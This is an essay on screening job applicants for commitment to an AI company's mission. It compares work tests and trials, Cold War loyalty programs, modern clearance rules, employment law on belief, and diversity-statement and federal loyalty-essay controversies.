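Someone who reached the second interview in Open Philanthropy's hiring round had put in about 20 hours and earned $1,100. Another person, who applied to similar organizations that year, logged 101 hours on specific applications. They could do this because they had more than $10,000 in savings and parents who could offer them a place to live. Payment helps people without such support, but it doesn't give a parent with a full-time job more free time.

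Long trials exclude more people than tests do, because they usually require quitting a job without the promise of another. Muehlhauser found it reassuring that fewer than 1 percent of Open Philanthropy's applicants explicitly withdrew, but that figure leaves out everyone who read about the three-month trial and never applied.

Visas are another obstacle. About 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's applicants, and 30 percent of those who did best on the tests, would have needed one to work in the United States. METR pays for tests and trials only where visa and other restrictions allow it. Anthropic sponsors visas for many permanent employees but not for fellows, so a foreign engineer could qualify for a permanent job there but not for the fellowship that might lead to it.

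Fellowships are expensive for employers too. Anthropic's 2026 rates are $3,850 a week in stipend and about $15,000 a month for computing, so a fellow costs about $125,000 over four months. If 35 percent join the company, each hire costs roughly $360,000, before counting the mentors' time. Much of this money pays for research that Anthropic wanted anyway, so the cost of the fellowship as a hiring method is lower.

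### Take-home tests that AI can pass

AI has made take-home tests much less informative. About 1,000 people took the first version of Hume's test over a year and a half. It helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineers, including several straight from college who turned out to be among its best. But by May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume wrote a harder version with a two-hour limit, and a few months later Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score in that time.

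Other employers have had the same trouble. Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* reports that AI tools could solve most of the technical tasks in the company's two-year-old interview within a couple of minutes. Some candidates also used AI to answer screening questions during live calls.

Anthropic has also changed its rules on applicants' use of AI. In May 2025, *Anthropic issues ironic warning to job applicants* (Burleigh, 2025) reported that the company was asking people not to use AI at all when they applied. By July, Anthropic had relaxed this rule for written applications, but it still told people to do take-home tests without AI unless the instructions allowed it, as they do for Hume's test.

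A ban on using AI models is hard to enforce in an unsupervised work test. If 30 of 100 applicants secretly use a model that outperforms nearly everyone, they will take most of the top places. The employer will then have selected people who break rules when they think they can get away with it, which is worse for an AI safety team than choosing at random.

Hume decided against a ban and wrote a third version of strange puzzles, in which programs can use only a tiny set of instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume tried it on. In January 2026, Hume reported that early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work well, but regretted that the test no longer resembled the job. That could make it less valid, because Sackett and colleagues found that the best predictors tend to be built around a particular job. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may be able to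 solve the puzzles.

An employer can avoid the problem by supervising the test or by letting applicants use AI and judging whether they catch its mistakes. METR's two days in person make supervision easy, but they cost far more per applicant than a take-home test.

### Comparing the three methods

Because the costs differ so much, an employer that uses all three methods would normally save the trial for a few serious candidates. The validity figures in the table are for predicting job performance. The range for interviews comes from ordinary job interviews, since nobody has published a figure for how well a values interview predicts conduct at an AI company.

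| Method | Typical cost | Validity for performance | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values interview | About an hour each for the applicant and an employee, plus preparation | 0.19 if unstructured, 0.42 if structured | What applicants say about their motives and past conduct |
| Work test | 2 to 12 hours for each applicant, often paid, plus grading | 0.33, from studies that predate capable AI | Skill when the applicant is trying hard |
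| Trial period | From two days to four months of pay, plus supervision | 0.44 in the 1998 summary, with no revised figure | Everyday work, including care and cooperation, from someone who still wants an offer |

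## What Cold War loyalty programs did to science

An employer that can't learn what applicants believe from an interview or a work test could investigate their past instead. The US government did this to millions of people through loyalty programs in the 1940s and 1950s, to find Communists who might serve the Soviet Union. It judged whether employees' beliefs and associations made them fit for public or secret work. Some scientists had given the Soviets atomic secrets, but the programs also deprived the country of several scientists it needed and led many others to keep quiet.

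### How a loyalty case worked

President Harry Truman created the main loyalty program in March 1947 with *Executive Order 9835* (Truman Library). The order required an investigation of everyone who entered civilian employment in the executive branch, and it had the FBI check the names of everyone who already worked there.

Suppose a government chemist had joined a group in 1937 that raised money for the losing side in Spain's civil war, and the attorney general later put the group on his list of subversive organizations. The FBI would find her name in its files, and investigators would talk to her former employers. If her agency charged her with disloyalty, she could reply in writing and appear with a lawyer and witnesses before a board of at least three people from the agency. If the board recommended dismissal, she could appeal to the agency's head and then to a central Loyalty Review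 Board, which could only advise. The order guaranteed these rights to employees but not to applicants.

The FBI could keep its informants' names secret, even from the agency that judged the case. In practice, employees usually got very vague charges and had no chance to question their accusers (Goldstein, *Prelude to McCarthyism*, 2006). A chemist might never learn whether the accusation came from a colleague who wanted her job. The commission that designed the program never defined "disloyal", but it listed activities for boards to consider, from sabotage to "sympathetic association" with a group on the attorney general's list.

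The standard of proof changed twice in six years. The table's second row comes from *Executive Order 10241* (Truman, 1951), and the third from *Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953).

| Year | Grounds for rejecting or removing someone |
|---|---|
| 1947 | Reasonable grounds to believe that the person is disloyal |
| 1951 | Reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty |
| 1953 | Employment not "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security" |

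Under the first standard, an undecided board was supposed to keep the employee, but from 1951 it was supposed to dismiss her. Eisenhower's order also told investigators to look for heavy drinking, drug addiction, mental illness, "sexual perversion" (which then meant homosexuality) and anything that exposed a person to blackmail, so an employee whose loyalty nobody questioned could still lose her job. The order left the final decision to agency heads and ended appeals to the Loyalty Review Board.

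Each change to the loyalty standard reopened old cases. Storrs (2015) reports in *McCarthyism and the Second Red Scare* that agencies cleared more than 9,300 employees after full investigations under the 1947 standard, then reopened at least 2,756 of those cases (about 30 percent) under the 1951 standard.

Some boards asked hypothetical questions much like those in a values interview. One board asked an employee whether she would tell her supervisor if her brother were connected with a suspect organization. She said she didn't know, and that "some things you don't know until they really happen", according to Time's *An Orwellian Glimpse*. She said she would report him if he planned sabotage. Her agency suspended her for nearly a year and then dismissed her, though her answer about her brother may not have been the reason.

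Many scientists also needed a clearance from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over nuclear weapons after the war. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the FBI had to report on a person's character, associations and loyalty before the commission could give them access to secret nuclear data. The commission screened contractors' employees as well as its own, according to the encyclopedia article *Loyalty-Security Programs*, so the rules applied to physicists who had never worked for the government. A professor who lost his clearance could usually keep teaching, but he couldn't read secret reports or advise on weapons.

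### Five million screened

Agencies screened more than five million federal workers between 1947 and 1956, according to Storrs. They dismissed an estimated 2,700, or about one in 1,850, and another 12,000 resigned. The dismissal and resignation figures don't include rejected applicants or the tens of thousands of people whom the boards eventually cleared, some after months without pay.

By an early count, the boards had rarely found anyone disloyal. Attorney General Tom Clark reported that 2,110,521 employees were loyal beyond question and that 6,344 had needed further investigation, according to Time's *Some Were Disloyal*. Of those 6,344, 883 resigned rather than face a hearing, and 44 only shared a name with a suspect. The boards had decided 1,092 cases and judged 59 people disloyal.

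The Press' *Loyalty Boards in U.S* (1951) reported that by April 1951 the government had dismissed 308 people for disloyalty, while 3,103 had resigned during their investigations. The resignations are hard to interpret because some of these people may have been Communists who expected to lose, while others may have been innocent people who couldn't afford a lawyer or didn't want their neighbors questioned.

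Later totals are even less informative, because Eisenhower's order grouped disloyalty with other failings. The Civil Service Commission counted 8,008 "security risks" who had left federal jobs, but 5,912 of those cases did not involve loyalty, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*. Time reported that Republican politicians had cited an earlier total of 2,200 as proof of subversion under Truman without explaining that it included drunks and debtors.

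### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, and later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisory committee. His brother, his wife and several friends had been Communists. In 1943 he told security officers a false story about a friend who had mentioned a way to pass information to the Soviets. The government knew most of this during the war and kept him on, and the commission cleared him again in 1947. Two years later, his committee advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb.

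The Atomic Energy Commission suspended J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953, and a three-member board heard his case the following spring. The commission's lawyer could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers weren't allowed to see, and the FBI had listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission then voted four to one against him, citing his character and associations, a day before the clearance was due to expire.

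In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. Her order doesn't settle whether a fair board would have cleared him. Lying to a security officer is serious, and a defender of the decision could argue that it was reason enough.

But the commission had known about the lie in 1947. By 1954 the standard was stricter, and Oppenheimer had made enemies by opposing the hydrogen bomb, which powerful officials wanted. One of the formal charges concerned his advice on the bomb. The commission's majority denied that it was punishing him for his opinion, but any scientist who followed the case could see that officials might hold old friendships against someone who gave unpopular advice.

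### The University of California oath

In March 1949 the University of California added a disavowal of subversion to its employee oath. Three months later it revised the text to make employees swear "I am not a member of the Communist Party". According to an essay from the UC Irvine School of Humanities, the university had refused to employ Communists since 1940, and nobody ever produced evidence that any of the faculty belonged to the party. Time's *Sign Here* reported that the oath applied to 11,000 teachers and other staff, and that 13.5 percent of the faculty still hadn't signed after eight months.

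Faculty committees held hearings for people who refused to sign and recommended keeping 61 of them, some of whom later signed. In August 1950 the university's governing board, the regents, voted 12 to 10 to dismiss the rest unless they signed within ten days, and 31 professors lost their jobs. One regent who favored dismissal conceded that no regent had ever accused a faculty member of being a Communist, and another who opposed it complained that the issue had become obedience.

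A secret Communist could have signed the oath, so it mostly detected people who objected to oaths. People who signed could still lose their jobs. One Berkeley teaching assistant signed, but the regents found him unfit for the faculty at a hearing and dismissed him, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Fight on California Oath Continues*.

The university lost many more people than it fired. Another 37 faculty members resigned in protest, and the university dropped 55 courses, according to the Daily Bruin (2005). The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky left for Stanford. After the firings, others turned down jobs or invitations, including the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, the sociologist Robert Merton, and the physicist Edward Teller, who testified against Oppenheimer four years later.

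The historian Ernst Kantorowicz, who had refused a Nazi oath in Germany, warned his colleagues in June 1949 that oaths rarely stay fixed, because someone adds a phrase or changes a tense. The regents changed theirs within days. In 1952 the California Supreme Court ordered the university to reinstate the dismissed professors, but only because the regents had no authority to add to the oath in the state constitution. By then the legislature had imposed a tougher oath on all public employees, and the court upheld that oath. One of the dismissed professors, the physicist David Saxon, became president of the university in 1975.

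### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came from China to study in the United States and co-founded the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He became a professor at the California Institute of Technology in 1949 and applied for American citizenship. But his name was on a 1938 Communist Party document, according to *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*, a biography from the institute's aerospace laboratories. He lost his security clearance in 1950.

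Qian was furious and decided to go home, but the government forbade him to leave and kept him under something close to house arrest for five years, according to the Linda Hall Library. In 1955 it let him go in exchange for 11 American prisoners in China. Dan Kimball, a Navy official who had tried to keep him in the country, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian went on to lead China's missile program, and the Nuclear Museum credits him with developing the Dongfeng missiles.

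The loss may be smaller than this story suggests. The first Dongfeng was a copy of a Soviet rocket, and China would have built missiles without Qian, though probably later. He might also have gone home anyway, although his application for citizenship suggests he meant to stay. But whether or not he had been a Communist in 1938, he wanted to become an American, and the government's actions led to him heading a rival's missile program instead.

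Officials later exaggerated what Tsien took with him. A 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing listed his emigration as a transfer of Titan missile technology. Aftergood (2008), in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel*, points out that this can't be true, because the government awarded the first Titan contract the month after he left.

### Fuchs, Hall and the case for screening

Two physicists who spied for the Soviets had passed the wartime checks at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs had joined the Communist Party in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933. British security officers had reports of his politics but cleared him for atomic research, and the Americans relied on that clearance when he came to work on the bomb. He gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and confessed in 1950. Theodore Hall was 18 when Los Alamos recruited him from Harvard, and he began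 passing secrets within a year. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but the government never charged him, partly because its best evidence came from Soviet cables and it didn't want to reveal that it had decoded them.

Defenders of loyalty programs can point out that both men acted mainly out of conviction. Hall feared what would happen if only the United States had the bomb. An investigation that took beliefs seriously could have stopped Fuchs, whose party membership was on record. Storrs reports that, according to Soviet and American intelligence records opened in the 1990s, more than 300 American Communists, including technicians on the bomb project, passed information to the Soviets. In 1947 Clark told the commission designing the program that even one disloyal employee could be a serious threat, though he thought the government employed only about two dozen Communists. That was a reasonable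 concern where atomic secrets were involved.

This is a good reason to check people who handle such secrets, but not to investigate two million employees regardless of what they handled. Most of the spying also took place during the Second World War, before Truman's program existed, so the end of the spying is weak evidence that the program worked. Three weeks before he signed the order, Truman himself wrote to a governor that the country was "perfectly safe so far as Communism is concerned", according to Goldstein. Goldstein also reports that the White House lawyer Clark Clifford later called his failure to stop the program his greatest regret.

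A strict check on beliefs would also have excluded Oppenheimer, the bomb project's scientific director. Army security officers objected to clearing him in 1943, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, overruled them because he considered Oppenheimer essential. On paper, Oppenheimer looked like a greater risk than Hall, a teenager with hardly any past to investigate.

Britain is a rough comparison. Storrs notes that it had spies too but no comparable Red Scare. However, Britain had also cleared Fuchs and missed several Soviet agents in its own intelligence services, so its experience doesn't show that milder screening was enough.

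### Who stopped speaking

Historians think the programs did most of their damage among people who kept their jobs. In 1946, atomic scientists campaigned publicly for civilian control of nuclear energy and won. According to *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a Physics World review of Jessica Wang's 1999 book, the historian found that as the investigations spread, scientists' organizations withdrew from public debate and tried to bargain with officials in private. They won a few concessions at first but eventually lost most of their influence over science and security policy.

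Wang also found that most scientists who came under suspicion defended their own loyalty and did not question the system judging them. That was prudent for each of them, but it implied that the boards were asking a fair question. One of her cases is the physicist Edward Condon, director of the National Bureau of Standards. In 1948 a congressional committee called him a weak link in atomic security, and he left the government three years later, although investigators had repeatedly cleared him.

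Storrs describes a similar retreat among officials outside science. Case files declassified this century show that investigations cut short or redirected the careers of many senior civil servants. Many were left-leaning but not Communist, and worked on subjects such as labor, health insurance and consumer protection. People also stopped joining organizations and signing petitions because nobody could tell which group the attorney general would list next. Applications for civil service jobs fell sharply and were slow to recover.

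Nobody can count the opinions that people kept to themselves, and some scientists would have left politics anyway once the excitement of 1946 had passed. But hearing that a colleague had spent eight months answering questions about a magazine subscription was enough to make an employee careful, even if he knew nobody who had been fired.

### What clearance investigators ask now

The Supreme Court confined the loyalty program to sensitive jobs in 1956 and limited the use of anonymous informants in 1959. Clearances for secret work continued under new rules. A 1995 order, listed in *Executive Orders* by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), set up a single program for access to classified information. It entitles most people who are refused a clearance to a written explanation and a chance to reply and appeal.

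The government's adjudicative guidelines, which took effect in 2017, list 13 areas of concern. The one on allegiance to the United States covers support for espionage, terrorism or the violent overthrow of the government, but not unpopular opinions as such. Two others deal with foreign influence and foreign preference. Most of the rest are about conduct, including debts, drinking, drug use, crime, dishonesty, and careless handling of secrets or computers.

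Each guideline also lists facts that count in the person's favor. Someone who is paying off debt from a medical emergency can still get a clearance. So can someone who once belonged to an extremist group without knowing its unlawful aims and left after learning of them. Adjudicators have to consider how long ago something happened, how serious it was, and how likely it is to happen again. They would probably give much less weight than the 1950s boards did to a meeting someone had attended as a student twelve years earlier.

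The Aldrich Ames case supports the emphasis on money. Ames, a CIA officer arrested in 1994, sold secrets to Moscow for more than $2 million and paid cash for a $540,000 house while on a government salary. Checking his bank account might have stopped him, which a loyalty oath wouldn't have done.

The new rules still have some of the old problems. Agencies must still resolve doubts in favor of national security, so an honest applicant can lose a close case. The guidelines on foreign ties affect immigrants most, and immigrants have little control over where their parents live, so Qian might have trouble getting a clearance today even if nobody had called him a Communist.

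### How far the comparison with AI employers goes

The works by Storrs, Goldstein and Wang cover government programs and do not discuss AI companies. Applying their findings to mission screening is an inference that the historians did not make.

A loyalty board that dismissed a loyal employee made the same kind of mistake as an AI company that rejects a good applicant, but the boards were looking for something much rarer than indifference to a company's mission. If 24 of two million federal employees were Communists, boards that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly condemned only one loyal employee in a thousand would have dismissed about 22 Communists and 2,000 loyal employees.

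The two kinds of screening resemble each other more closely in their vagueness. "Mission alignment" is as vague as "sympathetic association", and an interviewer who can't say exactly what it means may reject people for their friends or their vocabulary. The government at least gave its employees written charges, however vague, and a hearing. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects get neither, so nobody can correct an interviewer who misunderstood a story. An employer could fix part of this with little effort by having a second person review the notes whenever a strong candidate fails only on values.

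The history also suggests where to look for conformity. Federal employees grew cautious because their cases could be reopened at any time, whereas an engineer who has passed a culture interview doesn't have to take it again. She has more reason to worry if her employer also considers belief when deciding promotions. Outsiders may be more cautious than staff, because someone who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason not to publish harsh criticism of its strategy now, even if the company would welcome it.

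The largest difference between these programs and an AI lab's screening is the government's power. It could call people before Congress and take away their passports, and it stopped Qian from leaving the country. Its judgments also followed people from job to job. Goldstein found that state governments, defense contractors and even hotels used the attorney general's list, which was officially meant only to guide federal hiring. Storrs cites a 1958 estimate that about a fifth of American workers faced some kind of loyalty test. An engineer rejected by Anthropic can still apply to OpenAI, which need not learn of the rejection.

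Small safety nonprofits are a partial exception. They have few funders, and their hiring managers often know each other, so one manager's remark that an applicant "isn't really aligned" could keep the applicant from being hired at several of them. This would be gossip rather than an official blacklist, but the applicant would have just as little chance to answer it.

AI companies have secrets worth stealing, including model weights, and a foreign government might well try to recruit someone who guards them. For those jobs, modern clearance rules are a better model than either the loyalty boards or interviews about AI catastrophe. An employer could check for unexplained wealth and past dishonesty, log who copies what, and require two people to approve access. It could then ask about AI risk only when hiring for jobs where the answers matter. The federal loyalty program covered typists and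 physicists alike for nine years before the Supreme Court made a similar distinction between jobs.

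## What the law allows, and belief questions in other fields

The US Constitution limits what the government can ask its employees about their beliefs, but not what a private company can ask. In most of the United States, an AI company can lawfully reject an engineer because she thinks talk of AI catastrophe is overblown. She would have a better chance of winning a claim in Britain, though perhaps still not a good one. Neither country seems to have a reported ruling on belief or disbelief in catastrophic AI risk, so lawyers have to reason from cases about other beliefs.

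### Religion and politics in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with 15 or more employees from rejecting applicants because of their religion. The federal agency that enforces it counts moral beliefs as religious if a person holds them as strongly as others hold traditional religious views, but it doesn't count social, political or economic philosophies.

An estimate of AI risk probably wouldn't qualify as a religious belief. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against Paul Fallon, a hospital worker who had refused a flu vaccine because he thought it might do more harm than good. The court treated his objection as medical, not religious. An engineer who says AI has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity is likewise making a prediction about the physical world. She would have a stronger claim if she ruled out catastrophe because she believed God would not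 let machines destroy humanity.

Title VII also protects employees from having their employer's religion imposed on them. A company on Long Island had its staff take part in prayers and workshops based on a system called Onionhead, which the company said was not a religion. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that Onionhead was a religion under Title VII, and in 2018 a jury awarded ten employees $5.1 million. Asking Anthropic applicants how they would feel about losing their stock is very different from making employees pray.

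Title VII lets an employer require a particular religion if the job truly needs it, an exception called a bona fide occupational qualification. An employer doesn't need this exception to require a belief that Title VII doesn't protect.

No federal law generally stops private employers from rejecting people for their politics, but some states and cities restrict it. California's rules matter most here because Anthropic and OpenAI are based there. Section 1101 of the state's Labor Code bars employers from adopting policies that control their employees' political activities. Section 1102 bars them from threatening to fire employees to make them follow or avoid a line of political action. Section 98.6 extends this protection to applicants. In 1979 the California Supreme Court read "political activity" to include promoting a cause as well as supporting a party or candidate.

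Suppose two applicants think the risk from AI is tiny, and one of them spent the summer of 2024 organizing engineers against a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans. A company that rejected her for that campaign could be breaking the law. It could probably reject the other applicant for his opinion, since he hasn't tried to persuade anyone. An interviewer therefore takes less legal risk by asking how dangerous AI is than by asking which AI bills the applicant has supported.

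### Grainger v Nicholson

Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects religious and philosophical beliefs, and it covers job applicants. The leading case on what counts as a philosophical belief began when Grainger, a property company, made its head of sustainability, Tim Nicholson, redundant. According to Brightmine's *Grainger plc and others v Nicholson*, he believed that humanity is heading toward catastrophic climate change and that people have a moral duty to prevent it. Many AI safety researchers could describe a similar belief about catastrophe from AI and the duty to prevent it.

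An employment judge found that Nicholson's belief was more than an opinion because he had settled views and lived by them, according to Thompsons' *Grainger plc and ors v Nicholson*. In 2009 the Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed that such a belief could qualify for legal protection and set out five conditions. Nicholson and Grainger then settled, so no tribunal decided whether the company had chosen him for redundancy because of his belief.

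The table applies the conditions to two people. One is a researcher who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, feels a duty to prevent it, and changed careers to do so. The other is a statistician who puts the risk well below 1 percent after reading the arguments.

| The belief must | Researcher | Statistician |
|---|---|---|
| Be genuine | Yes, and her career is evidence | Yes |
| Be a belief, not an opinion based on the information now available | Uncertain | Probably not |
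| Concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behavior | Yes | Arguably |
| Be cogent, serious, coherent and important | Probably | Cogent, but perhaps not important to how he lives |
| Be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and other people's rights | Yes | Yes |

The last condition excludes few beliefs. Irwin Mitchell's *Is a belief in English nationalism protected under the Equality Act 2010?* describes a man who thought a hospital trust had dropped him over his English nationalism. The trust said it did so because he had failed to declare a criminal conviction. He lost his case because his version of nationalism included hostility to Islam. Someone who thought it right to attack AI researchers would presumably lose too.

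The second condition would cause the most trouble. It comes from the case of Andrew McClintock, a magistrate who didn't want to place children with same-sex couples because he thought there was too little evidence about how the children would fare. His claim failed, partly because he was waiting for more evidence and had not reached a settled belief. The appeal tribunal in Nicholson's case accepted that a belief can be based on science, but UK Human Rights Blog's *The Grainger case* (2010) notes that the decision left open questions about beliefs that depend on scientific evidence.

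This condition could favor people who reason badly. An applicant who gives a probability and explains what would change it is describing an opinion based on current information. One who says nothing could change his mind sounds more like a believer, though he might fail to show that his belief is cogent. The researcher could best argue, as Nicholson did successfully, that she feels a moral duty and has arranged her life around it.

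The statistician may have an easier case, because the Equality Act also protects a lack of belief. If a tribunal decided that the researcher's conviction qualified for protection, the statistician could claim that an employer had rejected him for not sharing it. He would still need evidence that this was the reason, which is hard to get from a company that doesn't give feedback on interviews.

An employer could defend a belief requirement as an occupational requirement if it showed that the work needs the belief and that the requirement is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A safety nonprofit might be able to show this for a writer who argues for a halt to AI development, but would probably struggle to for an accountant. The Act has a somewhat easier test for organizations whose ethos is based on a religion or belief. To qualify for that test, the nonprofit might have to argue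 that its view of AI risk is a philosophical belief, which would be awkward if it presents the view as a conclusion from evidence.

Employers have more freedom to judge conduct than belief. In *Dr David Mackereth v The Department for Work and Pensions & Anor*, a Christian doctor would not agree to use transgender people's preferred pronouns when he assessed them for benefits. The Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled against him in 2022, although it thought the original tribunal had taken too narrow a view of which beliefs the law protects. The department could object to how he proposed to treat people. Similarly, an AI company could reject an engineer who said she would skip safety tests she considered pointless, whatever her reasons.

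### Diversity statements at Berkeley

Universities have tried scoring job applicants on a stated commitment. In a diversity statement, an applicant for a faculty job describes what they know about diversity, equity and inclusion, and what they have done and plan to do to promote it. The University of California, Berkeley, used these statements as a first screen for life scientists in 2018–19. The screen was one of several hiring experiments that shared $2 million in funding, according to the UC Office of the President's *Final Report on the 2018-19 Use of One-time Funds* (2019).

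In the largest search, Berkeley had five jobs to fill and 893 applicants who met the basic qualifications. The advertisement, UC Berkeley's *Assistant Professors* (2018), listed experience of outreach or service among the preferred qualifications. A committee read the applicants' diversity statements and advanced 214 applicants for further review. The other 679, or 76 percent, were rejected before anyone evaluated their research. If the diversity statement scores were unrelated to scientific ability, the best scientist in the pool had about a 24 percent chance of advancing.

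Supporters had a reasonable case that diversity statements were relevant to the job, because professors teach and mentor students from many backgrounds and a statement can show whether an applicant has done this well. *Diversifying faculty recruitment in biomedical sciences* (2023) argues that a diverse faculty makes research more productive and helps students from underrepresented groups stay in science, and that biased hiring is one obstacle to building one. If a committee screens applicants on their research first, that bias may also exclude some of them before anyone reads their statements.

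The biologist Jerry Coyne objected on his blog that the searches dropped good scholars for scoring below a cutoff and considered only race and gender (*Life science jobs at Berkeley give precedence to candidates' diversity and inclusion statements*, Why Evolution Is True, 2019). Abigail Thompson, who chaired the mathematics department at UC Davis, compared the diversity statements to the University of California's 1950 loyalty oath. Both critics could point to Berkeley's scoring guide, which gave low marks to applicants who said they would ignore students' backgrounds and treat everyone the same. Many people sincerely hold that view of fairness, so Berkeley was scoring applicants' opinions as well as their work.

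In 2023 a psychologist, J. D. Haltigan, sued over the diversity statement that the University of California, Santa Cruz, required from applicants for a faculty job. A judge dismissed the suit because Haltigan had never applied.

Universities began dropping the requirement the next year. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology did so in May 2024, and its president, Sally Kornbluth, said compelled statements impinge on free expression and don't work. Harvard's largest faculty followed in June and the University of Michigan in December. The University of California told its campuses to stop requiring the statements in March 2025. By then several states had banned them and the Trump administration was threatening universities' funding over diversity programs, so the withdrawals don't show that the universities tested the statements and found them useless.

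### The federal essay on the president's priorities

In May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the US government, added four short essay questions to applications for most civil service jobs. One asked applicants how they would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities" and asked them to name one or two that were significant to them.

An official defended the question by saying the president has authority over the executive branch and may ask it, according to Axios' *Critics warn of loyalty test in new White House hiring guidelines* (2025). OPM also compared the essays to the questions any employer asks to check whether someone fits the company culture, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Federal Job Seekers Will Be Quizzed on Trump’s Executive Orders*.

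After complaints, OPM told agencies in June that the essays were optional and would not be scored, and that managers should treat them like a cover letter, not an ideological test. But an OPM official said in a training video that the administration wanted hiring managers and agency leaders to consider the answers before making a final offer, according to Government Executive's *Unions sue over ‘loyalty question’ for federal jobseekers* (2025). An applicant who knew that a political appointee would read her file had good reason to answer the optional questions, and to do so enthusiastically.

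Three unions sued over the federal essay question in November 2025, citing Supreme Court decisions against political patronage, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*. In one of those decisions, *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), the court held that a government employer can require party loyalty only if it is an appropriate requirement for doing the job effectively. Loyalty is presumably an appropriate requirement for a president's speechwriter, but the essay question had appeared in advertisements for meat cutters and laundry workers, according to Axios' *White House sued over its "loyalist" hiring policy* (2025).

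On September 11, 2026, Judge George O'Toole blocked the Trump administration's "loyalty" question for civil service applicants. He wrote that the unions were likely to show that the government has "no legitimate governmental interest" in asking applicants about their political beliefs, according to *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants* (Raymond, 2026). The unions' lawyers said more than 70,000 job postings had included the question by then. The temporary order lasts until the court rules otherwise (FedScoop, *Court blocks OPM 'loyalty question' from use in agency job applications*, 2026).

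Judge O'Toole found that he couldn't stop agencies from considering answers they already had to the "favorite EO" question, according to *Judge halts 'favorite EO' question on federal job applications* (Wagner, 2026). According to AFGE, one of the three unions, OPM told agencies a week later to ignore those answers anyway. Wagner (2026) reports in *Following court order, OPM replaces "favorite EO" question for jobseekers* that by September 25 OPM had replaced the question with one that is less about politics and more about following instructions.

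The ruling doesn't affect private AI companies. A federal agency that tests AI models would have to follow it, but an applicant's estimate of AI risk isn't loyalty to a political party, and the agency could more easily show that the estimate is relevant to the job.

### Scoring guides, timing and the job itself

Berkeley, the federal government and Anthropic made different choices about how to judge commitment.

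| | Berkeley life sciences | Federal essay | Anthropic's culture interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring guide | Public | None, since answers were officially unscored | Not public |
| When the answer counted | First, before research | Late, before an offer | Mostly in the final round |
| Help with answers | Guides and advice online | Applicants certified that they used no consultant or AI | Practice with Claude, paid coaching |
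| Connection to the job | Teaching and mentoring | Weak for most jobs | Strong for some jobs, weak for others |

A public scoring guide makes answers easier to rehearse. UC Irvine's *DEI Statement Rubric*, adapted from Berkeley's, is posted on a job-hunting guide for graduate students, who can see which three topics earn points. But a public scoring guide also helps applicants who have no mentor to tell them what the committee wants, and it lets outsiders object if the employer is rewarding opinions. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its scoring guide this way. Having no scores at all, as in the federal case, is worse because a manager can give an answer any weight without ever having to explain it.

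Berkeley's statement partly covered past work, which a reference could confirm. The federal essay covered only what applicants would do if hired, so a person who disliked the president's policies could write 200 agreeable words about one of them. OPM banned the use of consultants and AI, but anyone willing to sign a false certificate could ignore the ban, so it mainly put honest applicants at a disadvantage, much as a question about worthless stock does.

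Asking about beliefs early in hiring loses more talented candidates than asking late. Berkeley eliminated 679 people based on one document, while an employer that asks only its ten finalists can lose at most ten. But an employer that asks late has already spent hours on people it will reject. Anthropic asks both early and late, with a written question on the application form and an interview in the final round.

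American patronage law and the British rules on occupational requirements both make an employer justify a belief requirement by the work a person will do. AI companies in California mostly don't have to, but for each job they could write down what someone who doubted AI risk would do worse. If they found nothing, they could leave questions about that belief out of the interview.
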